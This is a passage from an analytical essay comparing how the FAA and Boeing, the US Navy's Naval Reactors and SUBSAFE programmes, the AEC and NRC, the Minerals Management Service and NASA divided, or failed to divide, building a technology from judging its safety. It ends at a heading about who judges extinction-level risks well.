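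The FAA's own staff are meant to deal with new or safety-critical features and leave familiar ones to the company. Delegation supplies the practical knowledge that Downer describes, and it saves the agency money because the manufacturers pay the engineers. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

Until 2005 the FAA delegated certification work to individual engineers. The companies usually nominated them, but the FAA chose, trained and supervised them, and each had a regular contact at the agency. A 2005 rule, which took full effect in 2009, allowed the FAA to delegate to the company instead. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", and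 that its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had wanted fewer separate enquiries from Boeing's engineers.

Boeing paid these engineers under both systems, so the conflict of interest was not new. The new system changed who appointed them and whom they could easily talk to. One engineer who had worked under both recalled that designees used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and said "that check is no longer there". The old threat may have been weaker than this engineer remembered, because the FAA seldom removed anyone and in one case took more than three years to do so.

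The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, according to an international team that reviewed the 737 MAX after the crashes. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. Each engineer oversaw about 60 authorised representatives across all of Boeing's airliners. The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

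That same month Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former heads of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. As with the forensic experts, the true influence may have been greater, because the survey could measure only pressure that people noticed.

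### What Boeing knew about MCAS

Boeing needed to compete quickly with a new, more fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

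The committee's investigators traced what people at Boeing had known from internal emails, company documents and interviews.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or proposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four authorised representatives learned of this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA |
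| June 2013 | Staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative concurred |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
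| March 2016 | Programme leaders approved a version that could move the tail surfaces further at low speed | Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and officials who did not know of the redesign agreed |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Colleagues discounted the concerns, Boeing made minor adjustments, and the FAA did not hear of them |

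As advocates of dual expertise would expect, inside knowledge led some of Boeing's engineers to ask about the weaknesses that later caused the crashes, two or three years before anyone died. But their questions did not leave the company, so MCAS looks like a real case of a maker who spots a danger and does not report it.

The representatives' silence was not always deliberate. No rule required them to pass on such concerns, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that some of the omissions broke no regulation. Test pilots and other colleagues had also given reasons to think crews would cope. The warnings look clearer now than they would have to an engineer who had asked a question and got an answer from someone more senior. The silence about the ten-second test is harder to excuse, because FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and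 Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators, by name, as new. Even if that is true, the FAA may still have been badly informed. The agency knew that MCAS existed, but its office overseeing Boeing had delegated the certification work on it, and Boeing did not update the relevant plans after making the system more powerful. The officials who approved the pilots' manual worked in another part of the FAA and did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

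The international review team thought FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have recognised that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. But the FAA had missed a serious flaw before. After a battery caught fire aboard a Boeing 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

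Some FAA specialists also had trouble getting their own managers to listen, and on at least one issue, lightning protection on the 787, managers sided with Boeing against them. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the wider safety organisation's staff replied. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The committee called this regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it "partisan". The emails and test results are stronger evidence than the report's conclusions about motives.

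### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company selects for its certification unit, and managers who interfere with their work for the FAA can face fines. The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes closely match the failures over MCAS. But Congress kept delegation to companies, and the engineers in Boeing's certification unit still depend on Boeing for their careers.

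The FAA has since used short renewals to keep some pressure on Boeing. In 2022 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years instead of the standard five because it wanted to see improvements first, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In May 2025 it renewed the authority for another three years. Air Freight News reports that the agency had seen improvements "in most areas".

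Boeing also lost, and has now regained, the right to issue airworthiness certificates. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly when it leaves the factory, whereas a type certificate approves a design. The FAA took over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) then announced that inspections had found comparable production quality whichever of the two issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from July 20, 2026.

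Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks is unusually close to an experiment on whether it matters who the assessor is. The result is mildly reassuring about Boeing, but its employees knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. They were also checking finished aircraft against an approved design, which would not reveal a fault in the design itself, such as MCAS. Taking the final check away from Boeing had not guaranteed safety either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, and the FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate itself.

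### Rickover's programme

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain, went to the government's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after the Second World War to learn about reactors. In 1948 the Navy put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch. By 1949 an agreement between the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission let him run the work for both. His first submarine, USS *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955, and he led the programme until 1982.

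The programme, also called Naval Reactors, still belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which took over the commission's role. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's handbook (2025) cites laws that make the programme responsible for every stage of a ship's reactor, from research and design to operation and disposal. The programme also sets the safety rules and selects and trains the crews who run the reactors. No outside body licenses its reactors as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian ones.

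Two commercial shipyards build the ships, and other private companies make the components. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* puts the contracts to run the programme's laboratories at about $30 billion over ten years. But a small headquarters staff with nuclear expertise makes all the major technical decisions and writes the specifications. Its representatives watch the work at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors.

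The dual roles at Boeing and Naval Reactors differ in who gives the orders. Boeing's assessors worked for the company selling the aircraft, while the assessors at Naval Reactors direct the companies that sell the equipment. Naval Reactors headquarters has a stake in its own designs, and nobody above it checks them as a licensing body would, but a contractor cannot overrule it to protect a delivery date.

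Rickover wanted crews to understand why a reactor behaves as it does, as well as what to do about it. New operators spend 24 weeks in the classroom and about as long training on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. Officers take an engineering examination set by headquarters, and future captains return there for another course. The director still interviews officer candidates in person, as Rickover did. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) puts the number of interviews in the hundreds and describes Houston leading sea trials of two new submarines in 2025.

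The programme is expensive. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for its share in the 2026 financial year, or about $24 million for each of the 97 reactors in operation. That excludes what the Navy spends.

### What the safety record can show

The programme measures its experience in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* gives one of the Navy's latest totals, more than 7,700 reactor-years of "safe operations" from 273 reactors. According to the handbook, the programme has had no adverse effect on human health or the environment.

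Even if Naval Reactors has never had a serious reactor accident, its 7,700 reactor-years without one can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than about one per 2,600 reactor-years. Civilian power stations around the world have had three famous disasters, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 6,700. A navy with the same accident rate would have no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years almost a third of the time. Naval Reactors may well be much safer than the civilian industry, but the number of accidents alone cannot establish that.

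The comparison is also rough because ships' reactors are much smaller than those in power stations, though they have to survive battle shock and rapid changes in power. The Soviet navy is a closer match. A cooling failure aboard its submarine K-19 in 1961 fatally irradiated eight sailors, and an explosion while another submarine, K-431, was being refuelled in 1985 killed ten people. Naval reactors are evidently not inherently safe, so something the American programme did probably made its reactors safer.

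Most of the evidence comes from people inside the programme or close to it. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, the head of its parent agency called the safety record "near flawless". The programme writes its own annual environmental reports, and much of the information an outsider would need to check its engineering is secret. Congress's auditors visited its laboratories and other sites around 1990 and found no significant deficiencies, but they reviewed only a few places, at one time. A public list of minor faults, like those civilian operators have to report, would be better evidence about the risk of a major accident than another year without one.

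Whoever counts accidents also decides which ones to include. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 people aboard. It treats neither loss as a reactor accident. But a reactor shutdown may have left *Thresher* without the power to reach the surface, so a count of failures involving the reactor could include it. The loss of *Thresher* led the Navy to create SUBSAFE, a separate safety programme for submarines.

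### Explaining the difference

Boeing had strong financial reasons to hurry and to play down MCAS. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Across Southwest's firm orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, urged the programme's general manager to stop production, saying the military would have done so. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

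Profit cannot be the whole explanation, though. Boeing was also making money during the decades when delegation seemed to work, and the Navy's contractors earn profits too. Naval Reactors has faced deadlines as well. Rickover went from a new office to a working submarine in less than seven years, and the Navy now needs its next class of missile submarines ready to patrol in 2031. Schedule and profit pressures seem to do the most damage when the people under them can also decide what the assessor is told.

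Length of tenure explains less than Rickover's 33 years might suggest. His successors normally serve for eight years. Admiral Frank Caldwell, according to the U.S. Navy, took over in August 2015 and served about that long, but John Richardson served for only three. The leaders of the 737 MAX programme also stayed for years, the general manager for five and the chief project engineer for more than five and a half. A long-serving director can remember past mistakes and face the results of earlier decisions, but can also become too powerful to challenge. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme.

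Rickover argued that unless people could name the person responsible for a failure, "you have never had anyone really responsible". Boeing could name Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful version of MCAS. But Teal later told investigators that he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, of whom he said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Naming a responsible person offers little protection if that person doesn't know what could go wrong and has no direct authority over those who do.

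This makes technical knowledge a better explanation than personal responsibility alone, provided that the person deciding has that knowledge. Boeing had plenty of expertise, but it was spread among engineers who could not stop the programme, while the FAA, which could, had 24 engineers for the whole of Boeing. At Naval Reactors, the people who can refuse a design are nuclear engineers. Naval Reactors has also kept to one basic type of reactor since the 1950s, after a design cooled by liquid metal proved less suitable for ships. A simpler machine and long experience with it may explain part of the record that people attribute to the organisation.

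The Navy also has an incentive for safety that an ordinary seller lacks, because its own sailors live beside the reactors. Its nuclear-powered ships also visit more than 150 ports, and foreign governments could turn them away after an accident. But the Soviet navy also put its own crews at risk, and the crashes hurt Boeing badly, with its best-selling aircraft grounded around the world. People who would suffer from an accident are careful to prevent it only if they expect it and can act on their fears. Few people at Boeing seem to have believed that MCAS would bring down an aircraft.

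The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) credits the Navy's success to control over the whole life of a reactor, integrated oversight, standard training and a culture that treats technical rigour as a moral duty. These may all matter, but admirers writing after a success tend to treat every feature of an organisation as a cause. Comparing two organisations cannot show which of so many factors mattered, particularly when people chose them as examples because of how they turned out.

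### Conditions for a dual role

A dual role seems safest when the assessor has power over the people who build and sell the technology. This power is the clearest difference between the two cases, and it fits the details of MCAS better than profit or tenure does. The assessor must also know enough to question the builders without depending on their summaries. Naval Reactors has both the power and the knowledge. The FAA under delegation formally had the power but had too little of the knowledge.

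Engineers also need a way to report a concern to someone whose deadline it does not threaten. The lack of one did the most obvious harm at Boeing, and this condition is probably the easiest to create. The 2020 law partly provides it. But a protected channel helps only if the person who receives the warning understands it and has the authority to act, and the FAA's own specialists had found that their managers could overrule them.

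The Navy's other advantages are harder to copy. It is the only customer for its reactors, so it doesn't risk losing sales to a rival, and Congress pays for a large technical staff whether or not a new design goes ahead. A company that sells to the public has neither protection. A government could hire more engineers and appoint them for longer, but it would still be regulating a product that another organization could design and change without the government's consent.

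Both organisations could also check their judgments against how their machines performed. Naval Reactors examines used reactor cores to compare their performance with its engineers' predictions, and test flights gave Boeing several chances to reconsider MCAS. Someone in a dual role who had to judge a risk of extinction might get no such correction, so the Navy's conditions might not be enough.

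## When building and safety are put in separate hands

Naval Reactors kept both jobs, but Congress separated them for civilian nuclear power. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had promoted and regulated the industry for twenty years, and gave the two jobs to different agencies. Other governments and organisations have made similar changes, usually after an accident or a scandal. Safety has often improved afterwards, but accidents also bring new money, new rules and more cautious managers, so it is hard to tell how much the separation contributed.

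### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage them and to protect the public from them. The first serious test of this dual role came in 1956, when a group of companies asked to build a fast breeder reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history explains that engineers had much less experience with this design than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's own expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

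While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee overseeing the AEC only if the committee kept it secret. The commission then granted a "conditional" construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme.

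The advisers understood the technology and gave a frank assessment, but they couldn't stop the project or publish their doubts. In 1966 a blockage in the reactor's sodium coolant caused two fuel assemblies to melt. No radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform nuclear regulation. An accident that small doesn't prove the permit was a mistake.

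Congress considered splitting the AEC soon after the dispute. Its staff advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the advisory committee permanent legal status, made its reports on reactor licences public and required a public hearing on every application. In 1983 the National Research Council's committee on toxic chemicals chose much the same remedy.

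The AEC's regulators remained the weaker part of the agency. In the late 1960s their caseload grew sixfold while their staff grew by half. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reports that regulation received 3.8 per cent of the AEC's combined budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969, and 14 per cent in 1974. The regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, in an agency with technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

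Critics had many examples. When small-scale tests of an emergency cooling system failed, the AEC rushed out interim rules to avoid delaying licences. The hearings that followed lasted 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules. The AEC also announced a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine without studying the geology thoroughly, and had to abandon it when objections to the site from the state's geologist and others proved correct.

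The official history, which the AEC's successor published, also credits the AEC with making conservative safety assumptions and imposing requirements that the industry opposed. The AEC's attitude was already changing before the split. In 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their battles, and described its job as that of a referee.

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Critics expected stricter regulation, while President Richard Nixon, facing an oil embargo, had asked Congress for an agency that could license reactors faster. President Gerald Ford signed the law creating the two agencies that October. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) says both began on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission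 (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion until it became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The Senate committee also expected the new regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year. Most of the increase, $53 million, was for safety research, which the AEC's development side had previously managed. The committee thought the separation would be incomplete if the regulator had to rely on the promoters' research. So the law changed whom the assessors answered to and gave them a better way to learn about risks, and the effects of the two changes are hard to tell apart.

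### Three Mile Island and after

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. The separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) four years earlier. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" at the NRC. This was unsurprising, since nearly all of the NRC's first staff had come from the AEC.

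But promotion was only part of the problem. The NRC no longer had a duty to promote nuclear power, yet it still shared the industry's mistaken idea of how an accident would happen. Both had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would probably start with a large broken pipe. At Three Mile Island it started with a small valve that stuck open, and the operators made it worse by reducing the emergency cooling. Malfunctions like the one that began the accident had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

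The NRC then became much stricter. It tightened the training and licensing of operators, put more inspectors at the plants and set up an office to study operating data. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. These changes came soon after the accident and several years after the split, which suggests that the accident did more to cause them. The split may still have helped, because an agency responsible for promoting reactors might have responded to the accident by defending them, as the AEC had over emergency cooling.

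Separation has not stopped the NRC from worrying about companies' costs either. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for cracks. When workers inspected the reactor in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten through the steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

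### A regulator with no stake in the benefits

The industry's complaint is roughly the reverse. A regulator that deals only with safety is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity, so it has a reason to keep asking for more precautions. In 1994 several utilities paid the consultants Towers Perrin to study the NRC. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the consultants found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 per cent of surveyed plant employees reported retaliation for refusing. The utilities had an interest in these findings, though the NRC's inspector general confirmed some of the consultants' conclusions the next year. In 1997, however, Congress's auditors complained that the NRC was tolerating declining safety at some plants.

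Licensing did become slower. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence in 1976. The second received its permit in 1974 but could not operate until 1987. Separation can't be the only cause, because the average wait for a construction permit had already risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, when the AEC still had both roles. Utilities had also stopped ordering new reactors by the time of Three Mile Island.

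Part of this dispute is about how much extra safety is worth paying for, which is a matter of risk management. A law could leave the risk assessment to engineers who have no stake in the industry and still require whoever makes the decision to count the benefits. Congress took a small step towards this in 2024, when it told the NRC to mention the benefits of nuclear power in its mission statement. President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 by signing Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

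The NRC's independence from the White House has weakened at the same time. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. According to Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC*, the agency's membership, mandate and relationship to the executive branch changed more that year than in any comparable period of the previous four decades. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics fear presidents could use the ruling against the NRC. Earlier that month, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had defended its autonomy but argued that growing demand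 for electricity requires faster licensing, according to Acharya (2026) in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*.

In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh that counts 27 sets of rule changes under the executive order. One would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The letter questions whether the NRC has worked out the combined effect of all the changes. The burden of some of the old rules may well have outweighed their benefits. Longstreth and colleagues favour several reforms, but warn that going too far could lose the public support that new reactors need.

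The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional half, now also authorises some private companies' reactors. Another executive order required it to approve at least three test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, aiming to start a self-sustaining chain reaction in each by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the third had met the goal, and a fourth followed. The department describes the fourth test as running at essentially zero power. A test at that power reveals little about how safely the reactor would run at full power. In October the NRC completed a rule that lets companies use data from such tests when they apply for commercial licences. The NRC still decides on those licences, but some of its evidence will come from a department working to a presidential deadline.

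### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated their safety. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well beneath it went on to release about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up because he thought its three missions conflicted, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts.

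The presidential commission on the spill largely agreed, arguing in its 2011 report that MMS had a built-in reason to promote drilling and that revenue had come to matter more than safety. It also found that the agency's staff lacked the training and experience to oversee deepwater drilling. MMS had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew misread on the evening of the blowout, and it approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well the same day BP submitted it. The commission recommended a safety agency with its own enforcement powers, under a technically qualified director serving a fixed term.

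The political scientist Christopher Carrigan thinks people blamed the combined missions too readily. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) examines MMS, the Federal Reserve before the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster. All three had duties besides regulation, and critics blamed each failure partly on that. Carrigan argues that combining such duties can sometimes be better than separating them, for instance when the tasks need close coordination. A later chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, connects the break-up of MMS to public and political attitudes after the spill.

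Some facts about MMS support him. Its revenue collectors already worked in a separate division, based near Denver, so the engineers who approved wells in the Gulf weren't collecting royalties from them. Elected politicians had also wanted more drilling, and three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama announced plans to allow it along more of the coast. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* discusses an interview with Chris Oynes, the former head of the agency's Gulf office, and argues that MMS was issuing permits as quickly as members of Congress from the region expected. If so, a separate safety agency under the same politicians might have behaved much the same way.

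An Interior Department review after the spill found that MMS had about one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five in the Pacific. Both regions were under the same agency, with the same three missions, so the missions alone can't explain why the Gulf had so few inspectors per facility.

The commission's best evidence was that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had taken offshore safety away from its energy ministry after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people, and Norway had separated its safety regulator from its resource managers in 2004. But both countries also required companies to show how they would control their own hazards, and Norway gave workers' representatives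 a large role, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these policies from the effect of the regulators' independence.

Carrigan's argument explains this spill better than it defends MMS. Leasing and safety did share a division, and one inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Moving him to a separate agency would not have removed the temptation to go easy on a future employer, nor would it have improved anyone's knowledge of deepwater wells.

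Interior gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and revenue to a third office. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The three bodies were still separate in 2025, but all belonged to Interior, and the leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. Salazar made the split by order, without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could reverse much of it by order too.

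### Three separate powers in the submarine fleet

The US Navy separated building from safety without creating a new agency. On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank on a test dive after nine months in a shipyard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater. The yard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent below standard. *Thresher* had roughly 3,000 joints of this kind, so more than 400 may have been faulty when it went to sea.

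Within months the Navy began the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that bring the boat back to the surface if water gets in. No single official can decide that the work on these parts is good enough.

| Who | What they control | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Budget, schedule, and the choice among technically acceptable options | Waive a safety requirement |
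| Technical authority | The technical standards, and any departure from them | Certify a submarine alone |
| Safety and quality assurance office | Audits of whether the work and its records meet the standards | Change the standards to let something pass |

Suppose a shipyard has replaced a section of seawater pipe but cannot find the test record for one weld. SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", or facts that someone else can verify, so the yard can't rely on the welder's reputation. It can repeat the test, redo the weld or ask for permission to depart from the standard. The programme manager cannot grant that permission, even if desperate to meet a sailing date, but the technical authority can if its engineers judge the weld to be safe. The safety office then checks that the paperwork matches the actual pipe. The submarine gets its certificate only if all three are satisfied.

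At Boeing, an engineer who doubted MCAS had to persuade colleagues who were trying to finish the aircraft. Under SUBSAFE, the people who want to sail have to show that the submarine is safe, because a missing record is enough to delay it.

The separation of powers took time to develop. In 1985 the Navy, worried that discipline was slipping, made the safety and quality assurance office an independent part of the command that builds and maintains its ships. By then SUBSAFE had been running for more than twenty years, and the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in that time. That early record must be due more to the standards, the evidence rules and the engineers who enforced them than to the independent office.

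### What the submarine record shows

In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, the Navy has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the earlier period includes primitive boats and two world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. It has lost one, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. That is still a striking improvement, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. Of the three earlier losses, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, and inspecting pipe joints does not prevent either kind of accident. The fleet has also shrunk,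 and its equipment has improved. Britain's Royal Navy, which has far fewer boats, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951.

A 2005 accident provides more direct evidence. USS *San Francisco* struck an undersea mountain at high speed, crushing its bow and fatally injuring one sailor. The parts that SUBSAFE certifies worked. The inner hull held, the emergency system brought the submarine to the surface, and the rest of the crew survived.

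### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who feared serious damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but mission managers cancelled the requests.

The board that investigated the accident blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle's programme managers controlled its budget and schedule and could also waive its technical requirements. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it or kill the crew, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers. NASA had left more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for the previous ten years. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

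NASA already had a separate safety office at headquarters, which it had created on a presidential commission's recommendation after the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. But as at OSHA, the workplace safety agency, the separation was mostly nominal. Much of the safety staff at NASA's field centres still depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and the *Columbia* board found that they had little influence when it mattered.

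The board cited SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models. It told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board expected the authority to do its own engineering, including analysing hazards and looking for trends in faults, since an office that only read the programme's reports would know only what the programme had noticed.

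NASA's first attempt, fully launched in 2005, made the agency's chief engineer the technical authority and gave formal "warrants" to selected specialists. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this with a system that ran through the engineering managers at each field centre. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. They do not take orders or funding from the project they judge, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal it as far as the administrator.

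The system faced a hard case within months. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching *Discovery* because foam might still break off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that is only weak evidence that he was right. But as head of the agency, Griffin knew about the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it, whereas the engineers' worries about *Columbia* had never reached anyone so senior. In 2009 doubts about a cracked hydrogen valve did delay a launch by about a month while engineers ran more tests.

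The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after the *Columbia* accident. That record isn't enough to tell whether the new authority made the shuttle safer. Even at the old rate of loss, 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two-thirds of the time, and NASA had also redesigned the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

### Separate authority for people who know the machine

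The SUBSAFE engineers who can refuse a waiver come from the same profession as the people asking for it. They have worked on submarines and have the tacit knowledge to suspect a repair that looks acceptable on paper. But they aren't responsible for the schedule, and the person who is can't overrule them. In the formal model, this arrangement reduces the assessor's bias without adding much to their errors.

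The 1957 objection to splitting the AEC was that few qualified people would join an agency that only regulated. That matters less in the Navy, because an engineer can move from a design office to the technical authority without leaving the organization or losing touch with the work. NASA's revised system has the same advantage.

A safety authority inside an organisation protects against a narrower set of interests than a separate agency does. SUBSAFE's staff can hold up one submarine, but because they all work for the Navy or its contractors, they are unlikely to say that the country should not build submarines. The NRC can refuse to license an entire design. SUBSAFE was also set up after a wreck whose cause was fairly clear. Three groups of submarine engineers can check each other's work on flooding, but if a danger is new to the whole profession, all three may miss it, as regulators and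 industry did before Three Mile Island.

The arrangement also depends on suppliers' employees reporting test results honestly. For about thirty years Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Her employer discovered it in 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test records. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021. She told investigators she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require a test at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

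## Who judges extinction-level risks well

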